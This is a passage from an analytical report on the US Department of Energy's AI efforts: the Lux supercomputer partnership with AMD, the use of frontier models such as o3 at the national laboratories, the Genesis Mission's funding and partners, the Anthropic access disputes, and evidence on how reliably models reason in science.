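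Most fusion specialists expect commercial power later than Wright's dates. In 2021 a panel of the US National Academies recommended a pilot plant that would produce electricity between 2035 and 2040. ITER plans to begin using its full fusion fuel in 2039. Private companies are more optimistic. Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, though most of its competitors have given dates in the 2030s.

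Wright's forecast of "practical pathways" is easy to defend because a convincing design might count as one. If he meant a working power plant, he is very likely to be wrong. Since he spoke, DOE has created an Office of Fusion, as FedScoop reported, but no company appears to have put fusion electricity on a grid.

The cancer forecast depends even more on definitions. About 70% of Americans with cancer now live at least five years after diagnosis, according to the American Cancer Society, so by one measure most cases are already manageable. For pancreatic cancer the figure is 13%. Wright was referring to cancers that are "ultimate death sentences", and for many of those his timetable is very short. A new cancer drug usually spends more than five years in clinical trials, and only about one in 20 wins approval. Most of the drugs that could meet his deadline would therefore have to be in trials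 already or enter them very soon.

Wright expected the computers to simulate treatments "down to the molecular level". Such simulations could help researchers choose better candidates and raise the success rate, but doctors would still need years to find out whether patients live longer. Even if Lux produced many good candidates in 2027, most would reach patients towards the end of his period or after it.

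He also said the machines would help manage the nuclear arsenal. The security level Oak Ridge describes for Lux does not cover classified data, so Lux can contribute only through unclassified research. The weapons laboratories have their own computers for classified work.

### The argument over the partnership model

DOE argues that co-investment will cut the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months", and that sharing the machine benefits both sides. AMD agrees, and Su called the deal "public-private collaboration at its best". The company gets a large test site for its products and a showcase for customers. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that AMD did well overall on the list that included Lux.

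Sharing the cost is probably the stronger part of this case. Federal budgets move slowly, and a GPU loses much of its value within a few years, so a laboratory that can get half a machine now may do better than one that waits for a whole one. AMD also says researchers on Frontier have cut one kind of plant-image analysis from 168 hours to less than a minute. This shows that scientists can make good use of a large AMD computer, but it is weaker evidence for this case because DOE bought Frontier through open competition.

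Lux has attracted little public criticism. Lockwood, one of the few outsiders to discuss its terms, describes them without objecting. The main arguments against the model come from established rules for public spending and public laboratories.

Congress wrote a preference for "full and open competition" into federal purchasing law in 1984, with exceptions. An agency that negotiates a deal instead gives up the rival prices that open bidding provides. DOE argues that speed matters more in an AI race. It may also have a better argument, which it has not used, if the deal grew out of the contest for Discovery, because AMD would then have already faced competitors, though for a different machine. Lockwood's description of Lux as the first phase of Frontier's replacement suggests such a link.

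A second concern is private use of a public site. DOE's rules for outside work at its laboratories generally bar the labs from competing directly with American companies, and cloud providers also rent out GPUs. Oak Ridge says nobody else offers access on Lux's terms, which, if correct, would partly answer this objection.

Whether taxpayers got a good deal depends mainly on how AMD's share of the cost compares with its share of the computing time. If the company paid half or more, researchers gave up hours that DOE had not paid for. If it paid a tenth, the public is subsidising a private test site, unless the hourly fees make up the difference. DOE and AMD do not seem to have published how much AMD paid.

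The last objection is that Oak Ridge depends on one supplier. Frontier, Lux and Discovery all use AMD chips in HPE systems, and programs tuned for one company's GPUs take time and money to move. AMD points out that ROCm, its software for programming GPUs, is open, so anyone can inspect and adapt it. That makes moving easier, but it is still expensive. DOE is less dependent on AMD across all its laboratories because it is also buying from Nvidia, but a rival's machine in Illinois is little help to a scientist whose work runs only at Oak Ridge. The partnership model could make the problem worse over time if the company that has already invested in a site becomes the easiest to negotiate with for the next machine.

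## Frontier AI models in laboratory research

The most capable general AI models, known as frontier models, come mainly from a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. DOE's laboratories began working with these companies through separate projects before Wright took office. Since November 2025, much of the work has been part of the Genesis Mission.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

On 30 January 2025, a few days before Wright took office, OpenAI announced an agreement to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with Nvidia chips at Los Alamos. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) would share the model.

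About seven months later, on 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. The laboratory had moved the machine to that network earlier that year. The planned uses included studying how plutonium ages. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so scientists can give the model secret data without sending anything to OpenAI. But an isolated copy soon falls behind newer models. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the announcement.

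In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI described the nuclear work as reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances, but did not say who would carry out the review or whether OpenAI could refuse a use. These omissions matter more now that the government has set a broader goal. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists faster design, testing and certification of nuclear weapon components among the programme's challenges. It does not name the models involved, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's review will apply.

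### The AI Jam Session

On 28 February 2025, nine laboratories held the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", a one-day trial of frontier models: Los Alamos, Livermore, Argonne, Oak Ridge, Brookhaven, Berkeley, Idaho, Princeton Plasma Physics and Pacific Northwest. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports about 1,500 scientists, more than 4,000 research questions and over 20,000 prompts. OpenAI supplied several reasoning models, and Anthropic supplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week.

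Wright watched the jam session from Oak Ridge. He told the participants he could not imagine how different the world would be in three to five years "because of what you're doing", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host ‘jam session’ to test AI models*. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who was with him, said he hoped AI would make scientists "10 times or 100 times more effective".

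Each scientist brought a hard problem from their own field, tried to solve it with a model, and recorded the prompts, the answers and their own assessment. This was much closer to real research than a standard test with prepared questions. But nobody worked on the same problems without AI for comparison, so the time the models saved could not be measured.

The scientists' own accounts varied widely. Plata and Yazak interviewed participants at Brookhaven for *It's Time to Jam*. Paul Baity asked a model to add a new kind of particle to a physics simulation. The model got the particle's spin wrong and could not identify which files to change, and he spent most of the day fixing errors before the program ran. He concluded that, for moderately complex code, instructing the model probably takes as long as writing the code. Kuan-Chieh Hsu did not achieve what he had planned, but found the model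 very good at collecting and summarising information.

Scientists at Pacific Northwest were more enthusiastic. Bob Runkle, a manager who had been unimpressed by earlier AI tools, was stunned by the quality of the answers, and the chemist Nancy Washton said she could do "five times as much" with AI. These are impressions from a single day. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025) promised a follow-up report on the findings, but the organisers do not seem to have published one.

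Under the rules in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), nobody could link published results to a particular model unless every participating AI company agreed, so even a full report might not have revealed which model did best. The rules also let the companies train their models on the day's records after the scientists and laboratory leaders had removed sensitive material. This was valuable to the companies because thousands of expert problems with expert comments on the answers are hard to buy.

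### What the Genesis Mission set out to build

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order required DOE to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that would connect the laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. A scientist could, for example, have an AI agent search old experimental data for a promising material, simulate it, and send instructions to a robot that makes a sample. Wright had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific challenge.

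DOE's larger goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which will be hard to check because scientists have no agreed measure of either. The department announced more than $320 million to begin work on the platform in *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), with some of the money coming from the tax and spending law passed that summer.

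On 18 December 2025, Wright and other officials met company representatives at the White House, and the Department of Energy (DOE) announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Oracle. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), all had signed memorandums of understanding, and each had either expressed interest in the mission or already had a project with the department or its laboratories. The listed organisations had therefore not necessarily started any work.

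The Department of Energy (DOE) launched the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to bring companies, laboratories and later universities into joint projects. The non-profit research institute RTI International runs it for DOE. By July the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. DOE (2026) said its partners had pledged more than $800 million in computing credits, model access, expertise and direct funding. In November it reported $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources. Nvidia's $1 billion pledge in October could account for more than half of the increase.

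### The 278 projects

In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for research on 21 challenges. It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as for any comparable call, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). On 22 July the department selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. Fewer than 6% of the submissions succeeded, although the 5,000 may include preliminary proposals.

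Wright took the response as a sign that "America's innovation pipeline is strong". It might also reflect how scarce other federal grants looked that spring, when the administration was proposing to cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion.

The Department of Energy (DOE) did not give the total awarded. If it spent the full $293 million on these projects, they would average about $1 million each. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to design, license and run nuclear plants more cheaply. Without it, the others would average about $840,000, enough to pay for a small team for a year or two. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) says that selection opens negotiations but does not commit the department to pay. By October the portfolio had grown to 297 projects.

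Brookhaven leads GridFM 2.0, which has a target of simulating up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in 24 hours. Reaching that target would let planners test far more combinations of power plants, lines and failures than they can now.

The White House's figure of more than $5 billion covers over 15 agencies and probably includes money that Congress had not yet approved. Skinner reported that the Defense Department alone planned to commit more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027.

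### What the AI companies give and get

The December memorandums contained few enforceable commitments. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a framework for sharing information and discussing "potential follow-on agreements". Anthropic wrote that it "seeks to provide" Claude and a team of engineers, who could build AI agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Google was more definite. Kohli and Lue's *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis* offered all 17 laboratories immediate access to AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses and research plans, and promised three more tools for early 2026.

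In July 2026 several companies attached figures to their offers.

| Company | Offer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $4 million of Codex, its coding agent, for about 2,000 researchers; $3 million for two large projects; up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million | Pledged in July 2026; o3 on Venado since August 2025 |
| Google | $40 million in AI use and cloud credits, including a year of Gemini for tens of thousands of staff | Pledged in July 2026; some laboratories already using its tools |
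| Microsoft | $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years; $20 million in engineering and other support | Pledged in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude and a team of engineers | Stated aim; Claude already at Livermore before the memorandum |

OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) lists the discounted access among its commitments, but OpenAI is still selling that access, at a quarter of the usual price. The free Codex access is worth about $2,000 per researcher, enough to try the tool seriously but perhaps not to use it heavily for long. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, called Microsoft's contribution "a mere drop in the bucket".

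The companies get detailed feedback from experts and may gain long-term customers. Google's free Gemini access lasts one year, after which a laboratory that has built its daily work around Gemini will have to pay for it or spend time switching.

Google offers Gemini through a cloud service accredited for government use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain in their Genesis Mission announcements how long they would keep researchers' prompts or whether they could train models on them. The executive order requires DOE to set common data and cybersecurity rules for outside partners, which may settle these questions in individual contracts.

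### Testing models for security risks

The laboratories also examine frontier models for dangers. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, to test a model in a Top Secret environment and learn how such models might add to nuclear risks or help reduce them. They later developed a classifier that sorts conversations by nuclear risk. OpenAI and Los Alamos have studied how scientists in biology laboratories can safely use models that handle images and other inputs as well as text.

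The companies need the laboratories' help with testing because they cannot judge some nuclear dangers alone. Much of the relevant information is secret, and the questions used to test a model's knowledge of it would reveal what to look for. The laboratories now also rely on the same companies for research tools, which gives the laboratories some reason to avoid conflict with them and could make the testing less independent.

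### Measured research results

Few published results from the laboratories include numbers. The clearest of those that do comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, where Steven Spurgeon's team is automating the search for new materials. The team connected Gemini to its instruments to calibrate and focus an electron microscope, which has to be done before the microscope produces useful images. Spurgeon said in Kohli and Narain (2026), *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*, that calibration time fell from over 90 minutes to about 13, and the manual steps for focusing an image from as many as 50 to two.

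This is a good task for AI because scientists can quickly see whether an image is sharp. The time saved also lets the team examine more samples. However, the Google blog post that reported these numbers did not include the number of trials or how often the model failed.

In a broader test on 1 November 2024, Argonne researchers brought scientific problems to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and recorded 180 conversations. In a survey afterwards, summarised in *EAIRA* (2025), half of them rated the model's solutions strong or exceptional, but only 21% considered them notably novel or groundbreaking. About half compared the model to a PhD student or postdoctoral researcher. The survey measured opinions, and nobody checked every solution by experiment. The results suggest that even this early model was more useful for carrying out ideas than for coming up with them, and models have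 improved greatly since then.

At Pacific Northwest, the mathematician Henry Kvinge uses Google's AlphaEvolve, which writes and improves programs, to search for patterns in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. He said the discoveries were "already shaping our future research" but gave no measurements. Google's best-known results with AI co-scientist, including possible drugs for liver fibrosis, came from biomedical research outside DOE's laboratories.

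### The disputes with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. At the time Claude was available across Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Berkeley Lab, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). FedScoop reported that Idaho National Laboratory was trying it for coding.

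Some agencies dropped Claude within days, and FedScoop named the Treasury and NASA among those that had stopped using it or planned to. It is unclear whether DOE's laboratories did the same. The order gave some agencies six months to phase Claude out, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the order on 26 March, so a laboratory that moved slowly might never have lost access.

The June dispute was shorter and probably mattered less. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Any laboratory using the models lost them for almost three weeks, but few research projects could have come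 to depend on them in the three days after their release on 9 June. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to a small group working on cybersecurity and infrastructure, and the order did not cover older Claude models.

Two later rulings could affect the laboratories indirectly. In August the judge struck down the Defense Secretary's instruction that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. That instruction might have applied to the companies and universities that run the laboratories. In September an appeals court let the Defense Department keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. DOE is a separate department, but its laboratories do much military research, and scientists working on Defense Department systems may have to use another model.

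### Reliability, data and dependence

Scientists' most serious doubts are about how the models reason. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) tested several models on tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum, the pattern of light or other signals it produces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.81 out of 1 on knowledge questions in this area but 0.31 on questions about reasoning. If a model reaches a right answer through bad reasoning, researchers have less reason to trust it on a new problem. The models tested were already old by late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

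Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate research ideas for *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. Without prompting, no AI model proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that a suspected effect does not exist, while people did so more freely. A laboratory that relied on models for ideas could therefore waste time looking for effects that do not exist. However, reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than simpler models, and scientists can ask for null hypotheses directly. Carlos Soto, who leads a group on AI theory and security at Brookhaven, expected real advances as models improve and scientists get better at framing problems for them.

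The laboratories are well placed to catch a model's mistakes because they can check its predictions by simulation or experiment. But these checks can use up the time the model saves, as Baity's day at Brookhaven shows. Models will probably help most where checking an answer is much faster than finding one, as with focusing a microscope.

Harmless facts can reveal something sensitive when combined, and a laboratory cannot easily take information back once a company has trained a model on it. The AI Jam Session's organisers therefore told reviewers to look for sensitive combinations as well as single items. This kind of review can work for one day's records, but it would be much harder to apply to thousands of researchers who use the models daily. For the most sensitive work, an isolated copy of a model, like the one on Venado, is safer.

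During the Anthropic disputes, officials twice disrupted access to a major supplier's models at short notice, which exposed another weakness. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask how difficult and costly it is for agencies to switch models. Some former defence officials, academics and technology policy leaders warned that blacklisting an American company would make the country less competitive.

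DOE has partly protected itself by working with several companies, and it says products for the Genesis Mission will be "architecture-agnostic", which should make it easier to change suppliers. In August 2026 it also invited companies and researchers to help build open-weight models for science (Department of Energy, 2026). Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, so no company can switch it off. The plan would give the laboratories independence only if the models are good enough for scientists to choose them over the best commercial ones.

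### Who chooses the problems?

The Genesis Mission had 33 official challenges by November 2026, and only research that fits at least one of them qualifies for its grants. Many of the challenges have a clear practical purpose, such as a cheaper electricity grid or faster production of weapon components, which basic research often lacks at the start. The $293 million funding call is also only about a quarter of the cut the administration proposed for the Office of Science in 2027, so it could not make up for the loss even if every grant went to basic research.

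DOE can answer that the challenges are broad. They include predicting how living systems behave and searching decades of space data for discoveries. Reviewers also judged the proposals on scientific merit. A subtler risk is that researchers will favour questions that AI can already handle. One of OpenAI's two large projects will map where models can make advances using existing knowledge, data and computing. The map could stop scientists from wasting effort on unsuitable uses of AI, but it could also draw money away from problems that need new experiments.
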